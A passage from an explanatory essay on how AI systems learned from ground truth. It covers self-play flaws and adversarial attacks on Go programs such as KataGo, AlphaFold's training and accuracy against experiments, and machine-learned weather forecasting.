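In other games, self-play can settle on wrong moves. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on two games that computers can solve. In Connect Four, the program's moves matched the solver's 78.5% of the time, and all 60 games contained at least one mistake. The true error rate is probably lower, since the solver also counts a slow win as worse than a fast one. In Chomp, players take turns biting rectangles out of a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The program found the right move only 61% of the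 time on a 9 × 10 grid and 47% of the time on a 10 × 11 grid.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training signal and left the search unchanged. On the larger Chomp grid, the program now played all 60 test games perfectly. The network could evidently learn the right moves, but self-play had not led it to them. Even with the solver's answers in its training, it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions that came from random play. These programs were not DeepMind's, and more training might have helped them. But *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela Chess Zero has similar difficulty with some chess positions where the winning move depends on whether a count is odd or even.

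### A strategy that beats superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger weakness, found by searching for one directly. A second program, the adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's parameters.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to end the game early, so the territory didn't count under Tromp–Taylor scoring. The attack worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it.

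The next adversary, trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a flaw in the play itself. It lures KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a loop, then captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make it much stronger than any professional, KataGo lost 97% of games. It still lost 72% with 10 million simulations a move, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

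Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, but people can learn its method. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without any help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against KataGo and four other strong programs.

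In response, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such loops. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and tried two of their own. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack it and KataGo learned to defend itself. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

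| Repair | Simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on loop positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on loop positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks still succeeded after every repair, although the repairs made them harder and more search usually helped. The adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another adversary exploited a second weakness in the same network by tricking it into giving away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games against it at 512 simulations a move.

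Every repaired program could defend against the attacks it had trained on but lost to slightly different loops. A person who has seen the trick once can defend against such variations. Since the vision transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and habits is under little pressure to explore strategies that neither side uses, and it can settle on a way of judging whether groups are safe that fails badly on loops. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents. On this account, the results KataGo learned from were all correct, but the dangerous positions hardly ever arose in its training games.

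## How did AlphaFold learn protein structures from experiments?

AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. It couldn't get its ground truth by playing games, because no set of rules gives a program the true shape of a protein.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, and databases hold billions of these sequences, but measuring a shape takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of different proteins with known structures at around 100,000. AlphaFold takes a sequence and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

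A simulator could in principle do this by computing the forces between the atoms, but such simulations need too much computing power even for medium-sized proteins, and the forces are hard to model accurately enough.

### The Protein Data Bank

Laboratories publish their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. Most structures come from one of three methods. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays and calculate a map of where its electrons are. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein, photograph them with a beam of electrons and combine the pictures into a similar map. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution and shows which hydrogen atoms are close together.

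None of these methods gives a list of atoms directly. Researchers use software to build a model of the atoms that fits the map or the distances, and they deposit that model in the PDB. So AlphaFold's ground truth includes some human interpretation, although the measurements constrain it.

### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2, the version that DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020, starts by searching databases for related proteins, many of them from other species. It lines up their sequences so that matching positions fall in the same column. These columns contain clues about the protein's shape. If the 20th and 75th amino acids touch, for example, a mutation that enlarges one may ruin the protein unless the other becomes smaller, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. If the PDB has structures for a few related proteins, AlphaFold can use those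 as well.

The network stores its intermediate results in two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each *residue*, an amino acid that is part of a chain. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein with 300 residues needs 90,000 entries. Each of the network's 48 blocks of layers updates both tables, using each to improve the other.

Jumper and colleagues designed some of these updates around triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The network updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of a triangle, which helps it reach distances that are all possible in a single structure.

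The last part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into positions. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them in several steps. Neighbouring pieces don't have to stay attached during these steps, so the module can correct one part of the chain without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input.

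To see how the shape develops, Jumper and colleagues trained additional structure modules to read out the network's predicted structure after each block. The network runs through its 48 blocks four times, so this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For some proteins, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the shape almost to the end.

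### Learning from atom positions

During training, a program compares each predicted structure with the one in the PDB. It lays one over the other so that a single residue has the same position and orientation in both, then measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position. It repeats this for the other residues. The main part of the loss is the average of all these distances, with a cap on large ones:

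loss = average of min(d, cap)

Here d is the distance between an atom's predicted and true positions in one of the overlays. If the cap is 10 Å and three atoms are off by 1, 2 and 30 Å, the average error is (1 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 4.3 Å. Without the cap it would be 11 Å, mostly because of the one badly placed atom. Lining up the structures on one residue at a time penalises atoms that are in the wrong place relative to their neighbours. It also lets the network learn to tell a protein from its mirror image, which has all the same distances between atoms.

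The network trained on Protein Data Bank entries released by the end of April 2018. It also trained to predict amino acids hidden in the related sequences, much as a language model predicts missing words. This prediction task taught it to detect which positions change together, without anyone specifying a formula for that.

Jumper and colleagues could reach high accuracy by training only on PDB structures, but they improved it by also training on the network's own predictions. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, most of which had no measured structure, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. Then they trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. They gave the new network only part of a protein or fewer related sequences, so it couldn't simply copy the first network's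 predictions.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from targets it had produced itself, but search improved those targets and the rules of Go determined the winner. No experiments tested AlphaFold's extra examples, so Jumper and colleagues relied on the network's own confidence estimates to keep bad ones out. The network had learned to make these estimates from measured structures.

### What the confidence score means

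AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score called pLDDT, which predicts the residue's score on a measure of accuracy called lDDT. A program can calculate lDDT once the true structure is available. It takes the distances from a residue to its neighbours within 15 Å and finds what share of them the predicted structure gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the shares are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the score is their average, 75. The network was trained to predict this score for its own structures.

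Jumper and colleagues compared the guesses with the real scores for 10,795 protein chains whose structures came out after the training data ended. The line that fitted best was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so a protein with an average pLDDT of 90 would typically score about 89. The guesses were therefore about right on average. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for many proteins to score well above or below their pLDDT.

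Biologists usually treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and one between 70 and 90 as moderate to high. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) checked how many ångströms off predictions are at these confidence levels. They compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystal structures published in 2021 and 2022, measuring the distance between the predicted position of each residue's central carbon atom and its position in the PDB entry.

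| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Such errors matter more for some uses than for others. A biologist who wants to know whether two proteins are distant relatives can ignore an error of 1.1 Å, because distant relatives may differ by 2 or 3 Å. The same error could be serious for a chemist fitting a drug molecule into a protein's pocket.

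A pLDDT of 95 is a prediction of how accurately a residue is placed relative to its surroundings, not a 95% chance that the placement is right. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a hinge, AlphaFold can predict each part correctly but get the angle between them wrong. A high pLDDT would still be correct for most residues. AlphaFold has separate scores for how the parts fit together. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) show in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* that a simple statistical correction turns AlphaFold's scores for the contact between two proteins into well-calibrated probabilities that the prediction reaches a given quality.

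AlphaFold is also much less confident about some proteins than others. About 36% of the residues in human proteins have a pLDDT above 90, and 42% are below 70. In the bacterium *E. coli*, 73% are above 90.

### A blind test of prediction

The best evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence first. Teams submit their predictions before the structure is public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structure.

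The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom is within 1 Å of its measured position when a program overlays the predicted and measured structures as closely as it can. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. A prediction with 60% of its residues within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 82.5.

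Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* that AlphaFold 2's average score in CASP14, in 2020, was 88. Leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, its median error along the main chain was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer PDB chains that had no close relative in the training set, and found a median error of 1.46 Å.

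Predictions for single proteins showed almost no improvement at CASP16, in 2024. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think that predictions for most single proteins already match experiments to within experimental uncertainty. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that for every protein, at least one team predicted the overall fold correctly. Most of the successful methods used some version of AlphaFold, and AlphaFold 3, released that year, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. Randolph wrote in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task it was built for.

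For the next round, CASP (2026) chose categories where deep learning had done badly, including antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, and proteins with several shapes. The results came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place for single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes. The team's EnsembleFold system runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their structures. The rankings don't show how much closer the predictions have come to experimental structures, which matters more for immune complexes.

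### What AlphaFold surpassed

Nobody can work out where more than 2,000 atoms go just by reading a sequence of 300 amino acids. The people AlphaFold 2 beat in 2020 were expert teams that combined the best earlier software with their own judgement. For much of CASP's history, such teams did better than fully automatic programs. By 2024 the best entrant for individual proteins was an automatic server, and *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* found that manual adjustments didn't significantly improve on AlphaFold 3's default predictions.

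Experts can still improve predictions on harder problems. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era*, an evaluation of 11 mostly difficult complexes, concluded that human predictors still outperformed AI, particularly on antibodies and nucleic acids. Human teams in such contests can use any software, including AlphaFold, so this result shows the value of combining human expertise with AI. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the leading teams in that contest beat AlphaFold's default predictions for complexes partly by choosing its inputs more carefully and generating far more candidate structures.

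There is a good case that AlphaFold meets the highest of the three standards for "superhuman", outdoing a whole field. DeepMind has released predictions for about 200 million sequences, most of which had no measured structure. CASP gives a reason to believe many of these predictions, since it tests the same ability on structures that were not yet public. But AlphaFold only outdid the field at predicting structures. Biologists willing to make the effort could still measure a structure, and usually got a more accurate answer.

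### Errors in the ground truth

If PDB entries contain scattered mistakes, a network trained on them could in principle be more accurate than the entries themselves, as ChessFormer outplayed the weak players it imitated. It would still reproduce mistakes that many laboratories share.

Predictions have sometimes helped to correct experimental results. In CASP16, the assessor of the cryo-electron microscopy structures compared how well the predictions and the laboratories' own models fitted the maps, and used the comparison to suggest improvements to three of the laboratories' models.

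The NMR cases are more striking, because NMR data often leave more room for interpretation. In CASP14, Huang and colleagues gave teams NMR data for MipA, a protein that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. Some teams ignored the data, yet their predicted structures fit the data better than structures other teams had built from them. Similarly, for 7 of 13 sets of NMR data in a 2018 test, the most accurate structure came from a team that hadn't used the data. Both tests used limited data, so they don't show that prediction is more accurate than a full NMR study.

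A low score can also be hard to interpret. AlphaFold 2's best prediction for one protein in CASP14, T1029, scored only 47 against the NMR structure. Huang and colleagues then used an AlphaFold model to guide a new analysis of the NMR data. The best score for another protein, T1027, was 67, and the data showed that parts of the protein move a great deal, so no single structure could describe it fully.

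Some researchers suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate than PDB entries in general. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this by comparing both with 102 high-quality electron density maps, which they had calculated from X-ray measurements without using the deposited models. They had used AlphaFold predictions to help calculate the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

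The deposited models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Some predictions were slightly stretched or bent overall, so Terwilliger and colleagues also warped each one smoothly towards the deposited model, but that raised the correlation only to 0.67. In one protein, AlphaFold assigned very high confidence to a stretch of chain that clearly missed the density, while the deposited model followed the density closely.

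They then looked at side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and often carry out the protein's chemistry. To keep errors in the main chain from affecting the result, they attached AlphaFold's side chains to the main chain of the deposited model. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, about 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. The true error rate is probably between these two figures. It was no lower for residues that the original papers discussed by name, which are often the ones that matter most to a protein's function.

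Proteins are flexible, so even a perfect prediction would probably differ somewhat from an experimental structure. To estimate how much, Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of PDB structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different ways. Matching residues in these pairs differed by a median of 0.3 Å, half the error of AlphaFold's most confident predictions, and only 2% of the side chains were incompatible with the other crystal's map.

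This seems to contradict the view that predictions of single proteins are as good as experiments allow. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of measure. GDT_TS ignores side chains and counts a residue as fully correct once it is within 1 Å, so a structure scores 100 whether its residues are all off by 0.9 Å or by 0.3 Å. The CASP16 assessment also used the best prediction from any team, whereas Terwilliger and colleagues tested single predictions from AlphaFold 2. A few deposited structures are wrong in places where AlphaFold is right, but when a prediction disagrees with a good crystal structure, the crystal structure is usually more accurate.

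### Moving proteins and unfamiliar ones

Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in a PDB entry. These entries often include other molecules that hold a protein in shape, so AlphaFold can learn the shape without modeling those molecules. For example, AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict zinc atoms, but it correctly placed the side chains around one in a CASP14 protein, presumably because it had learned what such sites look like when zinc is present.

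The same objective causes problems when a protein has more than one shape. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and the PDB may contain only the one that crystallises most easily. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes. Its assessors counted five as partial successes, but the predictions accurately captured a previously unseen shape for only one of those five, and the PDB already contained distant relatives of that protein in a similar state. Researchers still disagree about whether the methods can find a new shape or succeed only when the training data already include it.

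Other proteins have stretches with no stable shape, which biologists call disordered. Experiments often can't show these stretches either. A low pLDDT is useful here because many of the low-confidence regions in human proteins are probably disordered, but it doesn't show which shapes the chain passes through or how often. CASP16 tested whether teams could predict this for a flexible link of six residues between two parts of a bacterial protein. Teams could submit up to 1,000 shapes with a frequency for each, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

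AlphaFold also depends on having enough related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30, while going beyond 100 made little difference. Antibodies are difficult for a related reason. The body develops them quickly against a new target, so the sequences of the antibody and its target have not had long to change together. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two remedies: generating a very large number of candidates, and changing the network so that it relies less on these shared changes, as AlphaFold 3 does. In CASP16, the most successful team on these complexes combined many AlphaFold runs with an older physics-based method, but scores were still poor for three of the eight targets. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that the predictions of general coding agents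 also become much less accurate without databases of sequences and structures.

The effects of small changes to a familiar protein can also be hard to predict. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists the effects of mutations among the remaining problems, along with irregular regions and fine local detail. A mutation that stops a protein from working may change only one letter of its sequence, and almost all the related sequences AlphaFold finds will be the same as for the original protein.

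The results are worst for RNA, another chain molecule that folds into complicated shapes. CASP16 included 42 RNA targets. When the PDB had no similar structure, almost all the predictions were poor, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of training data, although RNA may also be a harder problem. In 2024 the PDB released only 116 entries containing RNA alone.

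In CASP16, AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules on their target proteins with a median error of just over 1 Å, better than any team in the contest. This average may depend heavily on familiar examples, because the drug targets were well studied and the PDB already contained related structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which this kind of method did much worse on new combinations of protein and molecule. Teams also had to predict how strongly each molecule would bind, which matters at least as much for a drug. Their rankings agreed only loosely with the measured ones, and didn't improve when the organisers gave them the true structures.

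## How did machine-learned weather models overtake physics-based forecasts?

Machine-learned weather models overtook physics-based ones by training on about 40 years of past weather. Their ground truth, like AlphaFold's, is an interpretation of measurements. Much of that interpretation came from a physical model of the atmosphere, so the machine-learned models depend on human theory more than the phrase "learned from data" suggests.

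### Numerical forecasts and reanalysis

A conventional forecast begins with an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer uses the equations that govern the atmosphere to calculate how these will change over a few minutes, then repeats this step until it reaches the day of the forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the most accurate models of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

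Small errors in the starting estimate grow, so forecasting centres also run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. If 15 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble show rain in Paris on Friday, the raw probability of rain is 30%.

The starting estimate is partly a forecast. Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so a procedure called data assimilation combines their readings with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. Suppose that forecast gives 15 °C for a town, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 18 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. Weighting each number by one over its squared error gives (15/4 + 18) / (1/4 + 1) = 17.4 °C. Real systems do this for millions of values at once. In places with no readings nearby, the estimate stays close to the physical model's forecast.

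A *reanalysis* applies the same procedure to old observations, using one version of the physical model throughout. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which uses the 2016 version of the IFS. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes ERA5 as an hourly record of the world's weather since 1959, on a grid with points about 31 km apart.

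### Learning to predict the next state

A learned model makes forecasts using patterns from past data, without solving the equations. During training, it might receive the ERA5 states for midnight and 6 a.m. on some past date and predict the state at noon. A program compares the prediction with ERA5's noon state across the grid, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Alet and colleagues used about 57,000 states, taken at six-hour intervals from January 1979 to January 2018. Nobody had to label them, because each state is the correct answer for the ones before it. Language models are pretrained in much the same way, except that the correct answers depend on what people chose to write.

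To forecast further ahead, the program uses its prediction as input. It predicts the state at 6 p.m. from the state at 6 a.m. and the predicted state at noon, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Mistakes can build up, so Alet and colleagues ended the network's training with runs of up to eight steps, in which it had to continue from its own predictions.

According to *GraphCast* (2022), Google DeepMind's model of the same name produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate physics-based single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain height five days ahead. The model was tested on weather from after its training period. The 90% figure doesn't show how large the improvements were, because it counts narrow and wide wins equally.

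GraphCast's training also gave it a weakness. It learned to minimise squared error, and *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains that models trained this way tend to produce forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose a cold front has an even chance of reaching a city by noon, and the temperature will be 20 °C if it arrives and 30 °C if it doesn't. A forecast of 25 °C always has a squared error of 25. A forecast of 20 °C or 30 °C has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, or 50 on average. Training therefore favours a forecast of 25 °C, even though the temperature will be either 20 °C or 30 °C.

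### Scoring a forecast of probabilities

The remedy was to train models to forecast probabilities, which needs a suitable score. The squared-difference rule from the earlier example of the rain forecaster is called the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In that example, where the chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty simplifies to

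(q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no choice of q can remove it. The other term is the added penalty for stating anything but 0.7. Squaring matters because with the plain difference, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain. Developers can also use the Brier score to reward language models for forecasts.

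Temperature isn't a yes-or-no matter, but it can be turned into many yes-or-no questions: will it be at most 20 °C, at most 21 °C, and so on? The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most x, and y is the actual temperature, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. In the example of the cold front, a forecast that gives 20 °C and 30 °C equal chances has F(x) = 0.5 between those temperatures. This costs 0.25 per degree over ten degrees, so the score is 2.5 whichever happens. A single forecast of 25 °C scores 5. Lower is better, and unlike squared error, the CRPS favours the forecast that shows both possibilities.

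DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles of this kind. It starts each step with random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible state of the weather 12 hours later, so repeated runs give different forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, in forecasts of up to 15 days. A single forecast took eight minutes. A later DeepMind paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), notes that the test scored GenCast against ERA5 but scored ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which its live forecasts start. This is common practice, because each system scores worse against the other's record.

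Newer models train on the CRPS directly, using another way of writing it:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over many draws. The first term penalises distance from the truth. The second rewards spread, so training doesn't push the network to make every ensemble member the same. Two forecasts are enough to estimate both terms, and Lang and Magnusson's model makes two for each training example. It produces different forecasts by adding random numbers inside the network, and needs only one pass per step, where GenCast needs several.

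The score applies to each place and variable separately, but the forecasts also get many combinations of them right. Alet and colleagues found their model about 10% better than GenCast at short-range wind speed forecasts, although it had trained only on the wind's east–west and north–south components. One likely reason is that the same 32 random numbers affect the whole map, so the network has to vary all of it together.

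### Learned forecasts at ECMWF

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in February 2025, and added an ensemble version later that year. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based IFS for most variables, in forecasts of up to 15 days. ECMWF still calls the IFS indispensable for the atmosphere's interactions with the rest of the Earth system and for fine detail, since the IFS has a grid spacing of about 9 km and the AIFS has one of about 31 km.

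The learned ensemble isn't better at everything. Lang and Magnusson compared both ensembles with weather station readings and found that the learned one forecast temperatures near the ground better than the IFS ensemble, but winds near the ground worse. It also forecast traces of rain in deserts. In April 2025, when up to 446 mm of rain fell in 24 hours in the southern Alps, both ensembles warned early of a possible extreme event but underestimated the highest amounts, the AIFS more so. Two weeks later, the AIFS forecast a heatwave in France better than the IFS did, with higher and more accurate temperatures from about seven days ahead.

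### Hurricanes and the people who forecast them

Storm strength was harder for learned models to predict, partly because their ground truth understated it. The strongest winds in a hurricane cover a small area, and ERA5's 31-km grid smooths them out, so even a network that learns perfectly from ERA5 will predict winds that are too weak. In 2025, the AIFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones well but badly underestimated their strength.

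DeepMind's solution was to train its hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a second record as well, a database of nearly 5,000 past storms in which experts had estimated each storm's position, strongest winds and size. Alet and colleagues found that the network's direct predictions of storm strength were consistently more accurate than strengths they calculated from its weather maps. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind says researchers don't fully understand how the model predicts storm strength so well from such a coarse grid.

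Live forecasts are made before the outcome is known, so they are better evidence than tests on past storms. The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025. That year the center's official forecasts of Atlantic storms had an average position error of 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the model predicted Atlantic tracks slightly better than the official forecasts at 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the model beat the official track forecasts at 48 to 120 hours, even though those forecasts set records for accuracy. The official forecasts of Atlantic storm strength were better than the model's at 12 and 96 hours and about as good at other times. The comparisons left out the first storms of the season because the model was not yet available.

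The model's lead in predicting tracks grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September its five-day track forecasts had errors as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, while its strength forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. In October the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Such cases are easy to select after the event, and Hogsett says that conventional models did better on some other storms (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*).

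A learned model has often been more accurate than expert forecasters who could see its predictions, along with many others, before issuing their own. However, the forecasters give up some accuracy on purpose. Lowry explains that they change a forecast gradually because a city can't start and stop an evacuation every six hours, whereas DeepMind's forecasts sometimes jump from one run to the next.

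The record used to score forecasts also involves some judgement. After each season, the center's staff work out a "best track" for every storm, smoothing out brief wobbles by eye. Cangialosi and colleagues say that this track can be 5 to 10 miles or more from a hurricane's actual position at a given hour. That matters little for a five-day forecast. The staff are also judging the storm from observations, not rating the forecasts.

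### How independent are these models of physics?

A network trained on ERA5 can outperform the kind of physical model that helped produce it, because observations keep correcting ERA5. Suppose the IFS always makes a certain valley too warm by the second day of a forecast. In ERA5, thermometer readings correct the valley's temperature downward, so the network learns the cooler values. It can learn to correct the physical model's errors wherever there were enough observations to reveal them, but elsewhere it learns whatever the physical model filled in.

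An upgrade of the IFS in May 2026 let ECMWF test how closely learned models depend on a particular physical model. Learned models usually take their starting state from the IFS analysis, so researchers tested several of them on two months of weather, starting from the new version's analysis. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the upgrade improved the IFS's own forecasts but none of the learned models'. Two models that had trained only on ERA5 were about as accurate as before, while GraphCast, the AIFS and Microsoft's Aurora got worse. The developers of those three had trained them further on ECMWF's recent analyses, which improved their forecasts but also made them more sensitive to changes in those analyses.

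*Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Further training on data from the new version removed nearly all of this increase, leaving only a small one in the Arctic. The AIFS had evidently learned some characteristics of the old physical model as well as the behaviour of the atmosphere.

The choice of ground truth can also decide which model looks better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted cases of record heat over land in 2022, with each case being one grid cell at one time. ERA5 had about 623,000 cases and ECMWF's operational analysis had about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Two learned models with extra training on the operational analysis clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored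 against that analysis. When they were scored against ERA5, their advantage mostly disappeared, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the IFS when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the operational analysis.

Readings from weather stations are a better test, although both datasets use them too. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations, and the two learned models again beat the IFS on record heat. Their Brier scores were 7 to 19% lower, a smaller advantage than when measured against the operational analysis. Lang and Magnusson found that the AIFS ensemble could look worse than the IFS in the first days of a forecast when compared with the IFS analysis, but not when compared with station and balloon readings. So the learned models' advantage is real,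 but its size depends on which reconstruction of the weather is used to measure it.

Some systems rely less on a physical model. Aardvark, which researchers led by the University of Cambridge published in 2025, takes in raw readings from satellites, stations and balloons, so it doesn't need a physical model to estimate the current weather. Its training still used ERA5 as a target. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP trains on observations alone. Most learned models still get their starting state from a physical model, and Wessel and colleagues describe systems that forecast directly from observations as only beginning to emerge.

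The weather models therefore support a narrower version of the second premise, that a signal independent of human judgement made superhuman performance possible. Nobody rated their forecasts, and the measurements don't depend on opinion. But the signal wasn't independent of human theory, because scientists used physics to turn scattered readings into a complete record.

### Record heat and unprecedented storms

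A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is more extreme than any it learned from. Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the chess researchers, found that learned models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken, and by how much, compared with physical models. Wessel and colleagues think much of this gap came from comparing different kinds of forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 40 °C, which would be a record, and an 80% chance of 35 °C. A model trained to minimize squared error should forecast the average, 36 °C, so it will never show the record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. A single run of a physical model shows one possible outcome, which will sometimes be the record.

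They therefore compared ensembles, counting a temperature as a record if it exceeded ERA5's maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. They tested DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, as well as the IFS ensemble with and without a standard statistical correction for its past errors. They treated the operational analysis as the truth.

| Ensemble | Brier score for records three days ahead, compared with the uncorrected IFS | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
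|---|---|---|
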